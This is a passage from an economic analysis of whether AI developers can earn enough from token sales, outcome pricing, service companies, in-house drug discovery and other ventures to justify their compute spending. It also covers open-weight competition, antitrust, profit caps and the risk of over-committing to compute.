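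Their calculation that high volume cannot make up for thin margins is also too pessimistic. They assume that developers keep 5 percent of revenue as net profit and must recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment from that profit within five years, which would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. But net profit is what remains after subtracting depreciation, the yearly charge for wearing out buildings and chips, so revenue has already covered most of the investment. If $4 trillion of equipment wears out over five years, depreciation is $800 billion a year. If other costs are just as large, revenue of about $1.7 trillion a year would cover both and leave a 5 percent margin. That is still an enormous sum, but about a tenth of their lower figure.

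Nearly everything on their list is a better way of selling. A company that hires a digital worker gives it tasks and keeps what it produces, much as it would with an agency contractor. Developers that succeed at selling these workers could justify a lot of compute without running a business of their own, which supports the weak thesis and makes the strong one less necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic may not succeed, because Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no such software.

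### Payment for results

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed that the company earn money from scientific work through licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices tied to outcomes. Unlike token prices, these payments would rise with the value of the answer.

A developer might charge $1 for every customer complaint its model resolves. If the model resolves 60 percent, the developer earns an average of 60 cents per complaint, perhaps three times what the tokens would have sold for. The developer also pays for the computing used on the 40 percent the model fails to resolve, so a better model raises its profit. But a customer that finds the fee too high can buy tokens from another developer for 20 cents per complaint and handle the complaints itself. Charging for results therefore works best for a developer that is clearly ahead or whose customers would find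 it hard to leave.

Measuring the result is also difficult. Narayanan and Kapur point out that a fee per resolved complaint encourages customers to combine several problems into one complaint and the vendor to close complaints without fixing anything. Developers see little of what happens inside their customers' businesses and would need a different measure for each industry. A new medicine is easier to measure in one respect, because a regulator either approves it or does not. But many people and tools contribute to a medicine over a decade, and a drug company could reasonably dispute how much of the credit belongs to a model that proposed the molecule.

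### Service companies and stakes in other firms

Before many companies can use AI agents well, someone has to connect the model to old software, rewrite procedures and train staff. AI developers increasingly pay for some of this work themselves. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to build systems alongside customers. Peterson presumes the company hopes to earn the money back as those customers buy more access.

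OpenAI went further in May 2026 by setting up the OpenAI Deployment Company, which redesigns its clients' work around AI. OpenAI owns a majority and controls it. According to Axios reports cited by Peterson, outside investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 percent and a cap on their profits. An earlier report described a right to leave after five years with a guarantee from OpenAI. It is unclear whether the 17.5 percent is a yearly rate or a total. Investors who put in $1 billion for five years would be due $1.18 billion if it is a total and $2.24 billion if it is a yearly rate.

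Either way, the deal resembles a loan. OpenAI may have to make up the difference if the business does badly, but it keeps most of the gain if the business does very well. A company that was sure of success and needed only money might have borrowed more cheaply, at least if the rate is yearly. But OpenAI also gets partners who have a reason to bring it clients.

In the same month, Anthropic announced its own services company for medium-sized businesses, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic reportedly took a minority stake and committed about $300 million, so it has less control over the company than OpenAI has over its venture.

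OpenAI also has a stake of undisclosed size in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT service businesses and is introducing AI into them. Clients pay those businesses, and OpenAI gains only if Thrive distributes profits or OpenAI sells its shares for more than they cost. A stake like this yields much less than the businesses' revenue. For example, if an accounting group takes in $1 billion a year and makes $100 million in profit, the owner of a tenth of it has a claim on $10 million.

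Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, had free cash flow of $10.9 billion in fiscal 2025, which gives an idea of how much such businesses could earn. Under one demanding set of assumptions, Peterson calculates that OpenAI would need $330 billion of free cash flow in year ten to justify the price investors paid in March 2026, and Anthropic would need $367 billion to justify its price in May. A services business as big as Accenture would supply about 3 percent of either amount, or 7 or 8 percent of the amounts needed under his most favorable assumptions.

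Consulting also leaves less cash from each dollar of sales. Accenture kept 15.6 cents, while Peterson's demanding case assumes that a mature AI developer keeps 25. A developer would therefore need $1.60 of consulting revenue to replace $1 of its other revenue. AI could change this if agents did most of the consultants' work. If a firm had Accenture's $69.7 billion of revenue and turned half of it into free cash flow, that cash would be about 10 percent of what either developer needs. But clients would probably notice the change and ask for lower prices. Service companies make more sense as a way to increase access sales than as a replacement for them.

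### Discoveries with partners

A developer could most plausibly earn much more than the price of its tokens in science, because one discovery can be worth billions. OpenAI's best-documented case is its protein work with Ginkgo, which cut production costs by 40 percent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, however, and any share OpenAI receives is undisclosed.

A frontier developer could seek more ambitious terms by asking for both research fees and an ownership stake. XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines AI with robotic laboratories, has used both. In 2024 it expected more than $135 million in research fees over five years from a joint program with the energy company GCL. It also held 30 percent of a separate materials company. The fees pay for work whether or not it leads to a product, while the stake could become worth much more or nothing.

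Anthropic has so far concentrated on selling to drug companies. Jensen (2026) reports in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, will use Anthropic's Claude Science. Claude Science brings together the databases, laboratory tools and computing that researchers normally handle in dozens of programs. Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to healthcare and life sciences companies, said at the product's launch that Claude could run the work as well as help with it, MedCity News reported.

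Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes closer research partnerships with six organizations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. One partner, Divergence Labs, is looking for a food allergy treatment that would remove the antibody responsible from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in roughly a month, working almost on its own. In early screening, 20 of them removed the antibody from the cells, and three did so better than the standard drug, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. This laboratory result is impressive for a month's work, but most compounds that look good in a laboratory never become medicines.

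### Anthropic's own research

Anthropic has also begun looking for drugs itself. In April 2026 it used shares to buy Coefficient Bio, a start-up that was building a system to let AI plan drug research and handle regulatory strategy. The price was about $400 million, according to Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* reported that Coefficient was about eight months old and had fewer than 10 employees, no known product and no disclosed revenue.

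The price suggests Anthropic takes biology very seriously, but it is weak evidence that the company wants to sell medicines. Coefficient's staff joined a group that makes tools for the biotech industry, and their knowledge could be valuable simply by making Claude more useful to drug companies.

Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine is closer to an AI company using its own AI. Mithril was a one-person company working on two rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of diseases that weaken the muscles. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. One treatment went from an idea to tests in mice in less than 18 months, with positive early results. Tranbarger now continues the work at Anthropic, which expects human trials no earlier than the end of 2028.

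Anthropic chose to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and it expects the experience to improve its models and tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. This choice fits its public benefit mission and avoids competing with its customers. eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* noted that drug companies may worry about a supplier that moves into their business. A treatment for a rare disease can still earn a lot if its price is high enough, but a company trying to make most of its money from medicines would be unlikely to start with diseases the industry has passed over.

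The enzyme discovery is the clearest case of Anthropic making something new with its own AI. In September 2026 it announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system with DNA repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The new system is probably the "molecular machine" in Anthropic's prospectus. If it became a gene-editing tool, Anthropic could license it to biotech companies for royalties without selling them access to Claude. Someone would first have to show that it works in human cells and does something existing tools cannot.

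Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun out, has gone furthest toward using its AI entirely for its own work instead of selling access to it. It has its own pipeline of drug candidates and could earn money by selling the medicines. Peterson notes that it must also pay for testing, approval, development and marketing, which a company that sells access to its AI leaves to its customers.

### Why medicines take so long

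AI can propose a drug molecule in an afternoon, but researchers must test it in animals and people to learn whether it works. Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, though a spokesperson said it is not specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

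After laboratory and animal tests, a drug usually goes through a small trial for safety and dose, a larger one to see whether it helps, and a still larger one to confirm the benefit. A model can plan these trials and analyze the data quickly, but it cannot make a disease progress faster. If untreated children with muscular dystrophy lose measurable strength over a year, a trial needs about a year to show that a drug prevents the loss. Finding enough children with a rare disease takes more time. Regulators then review the evidence, and the manufacturer has to show that it can make every batch to the same standard and that the drug is stable in storage.

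AI can still cut much of the time spent on paperwork and planning. Enveda, another of Anthropic's partners, used Claude to draft a regulatory document in four hours that would normally have taken about three months. In a test on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. According to Dataconomy, Kauderer-Abrams has said that AI cannot shorten the trials themselves.

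Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, is more optimistic about the whole process. He thinks new AI models could cut development from 12 years to seven or eight, and that better predictions of safety could raise the success rate from 8 percent to 16. The two statements are compatible if most of the time saved comes before and between the trials.

A shorter wait and a higher chance of success both matter a great deal to an investor. For simplicity, this example assumes that the compound's $5 billion all arrives on approval and that the investor requires a return of 15 percent a year. The compound is then worth about $75 million today with a 12-year wait and an 8 percent chance of success, and about $260 million with an eight-year wait and a 16 percent chance. If development costs $150 million in today's money, the two improvements turn an average loss of about $75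 million into an average gain of about $110 million.

However, a drug company that buys access to the same model gets the same improvement, and it already has trial sites, factories and a sales force. An AI developer gains an advantage for its own medicines only if it keeps a better model for itself. Anthropic currently has a program that lets vetted organizations use its most powerful models for biology with looser safety restrictions, so it is not doing this.

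After the share sale, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* described curing diseases as Anthropic's plan to sustain growth and generate profits. The company's own medicines are unlikely to do that soon. If Mithril's treatment entered trials at the end of 2028 and needed five more years, sales would begin around the end of 2033, four years after the SpaceX contract ends.

A medicine that brought in $3 billion of cash a year would be a great success in the drug industry. Anthropic would need about 120 of them at once to reach the $367 billion in Peterson's demanding case. Even at Narasimhan's higher success rate, it would have to start with more than 750 candidates. Ten such medicines would make Anthropic a very large drug company but would supply about 8 percent of that amount.

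## Whether developers could keep the gains

Even if Anthropic's AI produced ten great medicines, the company would grow rich only if it kept a good part of their value. Suppose businesses gain $1 trillion a year from using AI and pay $400 billion for it, leaving them $600 billion better off. The software companies and consultants that supply the AI keep half of the payments and pay model developers the other $200 billion. A developer with 30 percent of that market has revenue of $60 billion. If it spends $35 billion on computing and cloud fees and $15 billion on staff and everything else, it has $10 billion left before tax, or 1 percent of the original $1 trillion gain.

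Peterson uses the formula *Scs* for the revenue step, where *S* is what final customers spend on AI, *c* is the fraction that reaches model developers and *s* is the share of that fraction earned by the developers in question. In the example, $400 billion × 0.5 × 0.3 gives the $60 billion. A developer that sells finished work can raise *c* by cutting out the companies in between, but it also takes on their costs, so its profit may not rise.

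History gives some reason to doubt that developers could keep the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the total value of their innovations, while consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. Some companies kept far more than that average, so the evidence on AI itself matters more.

### Open-weight models and falling prices

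Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which software can call models from many developers. Changing the model takes one line of code, so the gateway shows how customers behave when switching is about as easy as it can be. Open-weight models processed 11 percent of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026), more than half by August (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026), and more than 70 percent by October (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026).

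| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending, at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures imply that the average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. There is a similar shift on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, where the investor Tunguz (2026) found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of the volume he could trace to a named model. Both platforms attract programmers who like to compare models, so open-weight models probably have a smaller share of the whole market.

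Peterson notes that OpenAI nearly doubled its tokens on Vercel's gateway between June and July, but their value at list prices rose by only about 15 percent. This was mostly because customers bought a cheaper mix of models, rather than because OpenAI cut its prices. GPT-5-Nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, took 85 percent of the added volume, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The average cost of an OpenAI token fell to 58 percent of its June level, so twice as many tokens would cost only 16 percent more. The gateway's average price across all developers fell 13.6 percent that month for the same reason. If customers had kept June's mix of models, it would have stayed about flat.

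Large cuts in list prices followed. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that at the old price Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written in June, and its successor cost $2 and $10 in September. On the day that successor came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, priced 20 percent below Opus 5. Anthropic cut the charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by more, and that charge makes up most of a coding agent's bill. Woolf puts the total saving at 40 to 60 percent.

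Some of these cuts reflect lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 did. If a developer's price and cost both fall by half, its margin stays the same, but it must sell twice as much to earn the same profit. So far Anthropic has sold enough to make up for the price cuts, and its revenue grew by more than $5 billion between the second and third quarters.

### How readily customers switch

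*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Part of this turnover is harmless to developers, because a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next still pays Anthropic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took users from older versions of Sonnet. But customers also switched between developers. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025.

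Demirer and colleagues measured how much customers care about price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that charged 10 percent less served about 11 percent more tokens. If customers had cared only about price, they would all have gone to the cheapest host. The estimate covers short-run changes between hosts of one model, so we can't infer from it how many people would leave Claude for ChatGPT over a 10 percent price difference.

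Data from Microsoft's cloud also suggest that customers were somewhat reluctant to switch models. In a typical month of mid-2025, about half of the firms there used only one model, and most of the others sent more than 90 percent of their work to one. On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models that did equally well on tests, but they still processed only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. The 2026 figures suggest that this reluctance faded within months.

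Large companies are trying to stay free to switch models. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, several business leaders said their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* covered a conference where speakers said that open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping business customers control their costs.

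### The premium for the best coding models

In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway but processed only 30 percent of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. For coding agents, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Vercel concludes that companies compete on price mostly in the part of the market where customers spend the least.

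Paying this premium can make sense even when the gap in quality is small. Suppose a coding task costs $5 with Claude and 50 cents with an open-weight model, and the cheaper model fails one more task in every ten than Claude does. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to repair each failure, the extra repairs add an average of $10 per task, while the cheaper model saves only $4.50.

Revenue can also rise while market share falls. Total spending on the gateway grew 37 percent in July, so spending on closed models rose about 30 percent even as their share shrank.

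The premium looks less secure in the long run. Two Chinese open-weight models built for long agent tasks, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, account for almost all of the July rise in open-weight spending. Customers paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate for them, so these models compete for the work that earns Anthropic the most. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) found that GLM 5.2 scored about as well on a general index as GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. If that gap is typical, customers are paying extra for a lead of about half a year, which Anthropic has to keep renewing.

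Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market, because customers can threaten to switch to them. In October Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model three days after launching a frontier model that it sells. But Peterson notes that companies may stop giving models away once they get close to the frontier and have something valuable to sell.

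### What suppliers, staff and large customers take

About 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or $2.16 billion, came through cloud companies' marketplaces. The cloud companies charged $351 million in fees, about 16 percent of those sales and 7.6 percent of Anthropic's total revenue, according to Peterson. This is a substantial cost for a business that hopes for high profit margins, but it is much smaller than the cost of computing. Anthropic spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft receive much of that money as well as the fees, and they also own shares in Anthropic.

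The cloud companies can also influence which model a customer uses. Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. If Anthropic raises its prices, Google can send more of the work to its own model. Patience thinks whoever makes this choice for a business will own the relationship with that business.

Chip makers take a large part of what the cloud companies collect. In recent fiscal years, Nvidia has kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. While chips are scarce, a developer that finds a more profitable use for them will bid more for extra capacity, and so will its rivals. Part of any gain from general AI would then go to the owners and makers of chips, whether developers rented the AI out or used it themselves. A long fixed-price contract protects a developer from higher prices until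 it has to renew.

Employees are also in a strong position to bargain for a share of the gains, because a researcher who can improve a frontier model has several possible employers. OpenAI's stock compensation alone equaled 26 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. AI that could do the research would weaken researchers' bargaining position and leave more for shareholders.

Large customers can ask for discounts. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites. If both had moved to a rival, Anthropic would have lost more than $3 billion of revenue in those six months.

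### One, two and six developers in the same industry

A developer that uses its AI in its own business avoids the price war over tokens, but other developers with equal systems can still sell the same products. Dubach (2025), in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, expects several developers to reach AGI at about the same time and compete its price down to the cost of running it. Drug companies would then profit from better drugs and retailers from better stock control, while the developers would earn little. He allows two exceptions: a developer with a long enough lead to establish itself, and a company like Microsoft that also owns cloud services and office software.

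Suppose human firms review 100 million routine contracts a year at $100 each, a price that just covers their costs. For every dollar the price falls, customers want another million reviews a year. A general AI system can do each review at a cost of $20. If only one developer has such a system, it charges just under $100 and takes the whole market. It earns almost $8 billion a year, and customers gain almost nothing.

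With more developers, the result depends on how they compete. In the milder case, they compete on quantity, as the Cournot traders did with shares.

| Developers with equal systems | Price of a review | Customers' gain, $ billions | Joint profit, $ billions | Profit of each, $ billions | Developers' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 100% |
| 2 | $80 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 77% |
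| 6 | $46 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 36% |

Going from one developer to six raises the total gain from $8.0 billion to $10.9 billion, because more people can afford a review, but each developer keeps only 6 percent of that total. If developers compete on price, which is harsher for them, two are enough to push the price down to about $20, and customers get the entire gain of $11.2 billion.

These figures leave out insurance, sales staff and other costs that do not depend on the number of reviews. If those come to $1 billion a year for each developer, the market can support at most four, each making about $300 million, because a fifth would push all of them into a loss. High fixed costs therefore limit competition, but they also use up much of the profit.

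The human firms could also return to the market. If any of the six developers sells access to its system, or an open-weight model catches up, those firms can offer cheap reviews to customers who already know them. The sole developer would earn its $8 billion a year only until then, so a six-month lead would bring in about $4 billion, minus what it spent to enter the business.

A developer that uses its AI itself has a better chance of escaping competition when it can own the result. A US drug patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, so a medicine found during a six-month lead could stay exclusive long after other models had caught up. This is the best answer to Dubach's argument, but a rival's system might find a different molecule for the same disease, and a drug company that rents the model can file patents too. US courts have also held that only humans can be inventors, so a developer's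 scientists would need to contribute to the invention itself.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that the price of any work whose quality people can measure will fall toward the cost of computing. They expect profits to move to trustworthy data for checking results, proof of where work came from, and companies willing to pay when something goes wrong. A developer that reviews contracts might charge more than its rivals if it promised to cover losses from any clause its AI missed. It would know its system's error rate better than an outside insurer would, but it would need enough capital to pay the claims.

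This theory does not fit the present market very well. Anthropic earns its largest premium on software, which is among the easiest kinds of work to measure. Catalini and colleagues could reply that long programs are still expensive to check, so customers pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. If so, the premium should shrink as checking gets cheaper.

### Antitrust, taxes and state control

A developer that kept its best system for its own businesses might face an antitrust case from companies that wanted to buy access, but such a case would be hard to win in the United States. As Brookings explains, under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist does not necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with competitors. Courts have been stricter when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains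 in Aspen and had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. A developer that had never sold access to its model would therefore probably be safer than one that cut off companies that had built products on it.

A refusal to sell access also does little harm if the customer can go elsewhere. When Brookings wrote in March 2026, a coding company that lost access to Claude could switch to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google, or to a cheap Chinese one. The complaint would be much more serious if one developer had a system that nobody could match, which is also when that developer would profit most from using the system itself.

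A report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator recommends banning unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. The ban would protect a company like Cursor if Anthropic sold to other coding companies on better terms, but it might not force a developer to sell a model that it offered to nobody. Brookings thought a new law would be necessary and that Congress was unlikely to pass one in the political climate at the time.

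Governments can tax a developer's profits however it earns them. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent of taxable profit, whether the company sells tokens or medicines. If AI replaced much of the workforce, governments would collect less tax on wages and have a strong reason to tax AI profits more heavily. Amodei himself wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that progressive taxation would be the natural response to extreme inequality, and that it could target AI companies in particular.

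The US government has already stopped the sale of a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access three days later because of an export-control directive. Vercel reports that the controls ended on June 30 and access resumed the next day. Daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July had not used it before.

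Restrictions on sales could push a developer to use its model itself, if the restrictions still allowed that. But a government worried enough to block sales might also want a say in how the developer used the model.

### Profit caps, public benefit status and Microsoft's rights

OpenAI originally arranged for most of any extreme gain to go to a nonprofit. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had become enormously profitable, which the strong thesis predicts.

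OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, before later funding rounds. The Foundation also got the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Shareholders can now benefit from gains of any size, which makes the strong thesis more attractive to them than it was under the cap.

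Public benefit status by itself does not limit what shareholders can earn. According to Patience, Anthropic has separately promised to put an initial 5 percent of its equity into a Public Benefit Fund, and more as its value grows. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, near what some investors expected in October, the initial 5 percent would be worth $75 billion.

Microsoft's rights may matter more to whether OpenAI could keep the gains from using its own AI. Under the companies' earlier terms, Microsoft had no right to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. So OpenAI could in principle have kept AGI for itself. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after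 AGI.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Peterson reports that an April 2026 amendment continued those payments through 2030 under a total cap and ended the revenue share that Microsoft had been paying OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models could cost OpenAI more than the capped payments, because if OpenAI builds a general system while those rights last, Microsoft can use it too. In the contract example, a second user with an equal system cuts the first user's profit from $8.0 billion to at most $3.6 billion, even if no other developer has caught up.

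## How much computing capacity to buy before the revenue arrives

A developer can be right that general AI is coming, and be able to keep the gains from it, but still go bankrupt if the bills for computing capacity come due a year before the income arrives. A data center takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to reserve capacity long before it needs it, often by committing to pay for many years. Most customers make no such commitment to the developer. Anthropic's contracts, for example, let many customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

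Ordering too little is also costly, because customers who can't get capacity go to a rival. Amodei described both dangers at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to outgrow that plan about nine times out of ten.

### Why a believer in general AI doesn't buy more

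Two months later, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked why this caution made sense. Amodei had just put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent, and he guessed, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. Patel argued that workers with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners would be worth trillions of dollars, so someone who expected them that soon should want the biggest data center available.

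Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about the revenue. Once the geniuses exist, large companies still have to pass security and legal reviews, rewrite old software and change how people work. He thought the trillions in revenue might follow in one or two years, or possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long.

Amodei used Anthropic's annualized revenue as an example. It had been growing about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If the trend held, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting in late 2027, and would owe $5 trillion over five years. If revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold a year, it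 would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual compute bill.

Anthropic's results since then support his caution. Sacra estimates that its run rate was $80 billion at the end of October, slightly ahead of the tenfold trend's figure of about $68 billion. But revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, and four quarters at that pace would multiply it by 4.6. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year in February, it would now face the fivefold case.

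Developers also face this decision every year. A developer that accepts a one-in-four chance of ruin each year has less than a one-in-three chance of surviving four years, however large the eventual profit. A cautious order is therefore weak evidence that a developer privately doubts its own forecasts.

Patel's best reply, which is the strong thesis in brief, was that the geniuses would not have to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire them, they could start their own company. Amodei answered that clinical trials would go faster than people are used to, but not infinitely fast, and he returned to the danger of bankruptcy. His answer is persuasive for medicine and for most other businesses. A developer that uses its own AI does not have to wait for customers to adopt it, but it still has to build a business while paying rent on the chips. Trading would pay sooner,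 but the whole trading industry earns too little to cover a bill of this size.

Patel also suspected that Amodei's plans suited someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied this and said it was hard to see how revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030. In his slow scenario, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions.

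He added that the industry as a whole was already buying on that scale. It was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 (data centers are commonly measured by the electricity they draw), and growth of about threefold a year would bring that to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the total would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Amodei did these sums in his head, so they are rough. If they are roughly right, the industry as a whole is making the bet that he considers too dangerous for one company.

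### Each model as a separate investment

Patel then asked how developers would ever make a profit, since none of the three leaders was making one. Amodei answered that each model is profitable even though the company as a whole loses money. In his simplified figures, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion, and the computing to serve its customers costs $1 billion, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion to train a larger successor, so it loses $7 billion.

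The first two years in the table are Amodei's. The last two continue his pattern until the cost of training stops rising.

| $ billions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from last year's model | 0 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Cost of serving its customers | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of training the next model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Company's result | −1 | −7 | −70 | +200 |

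Every model in this table is a good investment, yet the company has to find $78 billion before its first profitable year. How much it loses depends on how fast the cost of training rises. If the next model costs *g* times as much as the last one, the company's profit for the year is (3 − *g*) times the last model's cost. It loses money when *g* is 10, breaks even when *g* is 3 and earns twice that cost when *g* is 1. Anthropic has been near break-even in 2026, but it publishes no accounts by model, so outsiders cannot check whether its models follow Amodei's pattern.

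The pattern holds only if a model stays on sale long enough to repay its cost. At Amodei's rates, the $1 billion model earns $250 million a month after serving costs, so this takes four months. If a rival took its customers after two months, the company would lose half its investment. Patel similarly said that a developer that stopped training would be profitable for about two months and then would no longer have the best model. Leaving out the cost of the successor therefore makes the older model look better than it is. Amodei's figures also leave out salaries and the cost of experiments that never lead to a model.

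Revenue must also keep rising in step with the cost of training. A model that costs $100 billion has to bring in $133 billion to pay for itself, about twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. Even a much better model can fall short of that if customers find the previous one good enough.

Finally, the cost of training has to level off. Amodei thinks it must, because compute cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that he expects to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, even with AI. But a developer that holds its spending steady while a rival trains a model three times as large may lose the customers who were expected to make year 4 so profitable. Amodei responds that the cost of entry will limit the field to perhaps three or four developers with distinct models, much like cloud computing, where margins are moderate but not zero. That could keep prices above cost, but the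 remaining developers could still try to outspend each other on research.

### When revenue reaches only half the forecast

Suppose a developer had $100 billion in revenue this year and expects $300 billion next year. It commits $180 billion to compute, half for customers and half for research, and budgets $40 billion for everything else. If the forecast is right, it makes a profit of $80 billion. If revenue reaches only $150 billion, it loses $70 billion, even though sales grew by half.

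With half the expected sales, the company needs only half the chips it had set aside for customers, so $45 billion of capacity is spare. How much it loses depends on what it can do with the spare chips.

| Use of the $45 billion of spare capacity | Money recovered, $ billions | Loss for the year, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it idle | 0 | 70 |
| Resell it at 60 percent of cost | 27 | 43 |
| Resell it at 20 percent of cost | 9 | 61 |
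| Cancel with 90 days' notice on the first day of the year | 34 | 36 |
| Cancel with 90 days' notice at midyear | 11 | 59 |
| Use it for research | 0 this year | 70 |

The resale price of unused computing capacity depends on why revenue fell short. If the customers went to a rival, the rival needs chips and will pay well for them. If every developer overestimated its revenue, they will all try to resell at once. A developer can resell only if its contract permits it, and many chips need special software before another company can use them.

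Cancellation saves the most, but only if the developer foresees the problem. By midyear, when it can be fairly sure, it has already paid half the year's rent and owes another three months. Research keeps the chips in use but brings in no cash. If the developer could have resold the capacity for $27 billion, and investors want a 15 percent return, the extra research has to add about $31 billion to the following year's profit. Amodei told Patel that each additional dollar of training is worth less than the one before, so that gain would be hard to get from a research program that already had $90 billion of compute.

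If the $300 billion arrives one year late and costs stay the same, the developer loses $70 billion in the first year, makes $80 billion in the second and finishes $10 billion ahead. But it needs $70 billion to reach the second year, and it may have to raise that money just after missing its revenue forecast by half.

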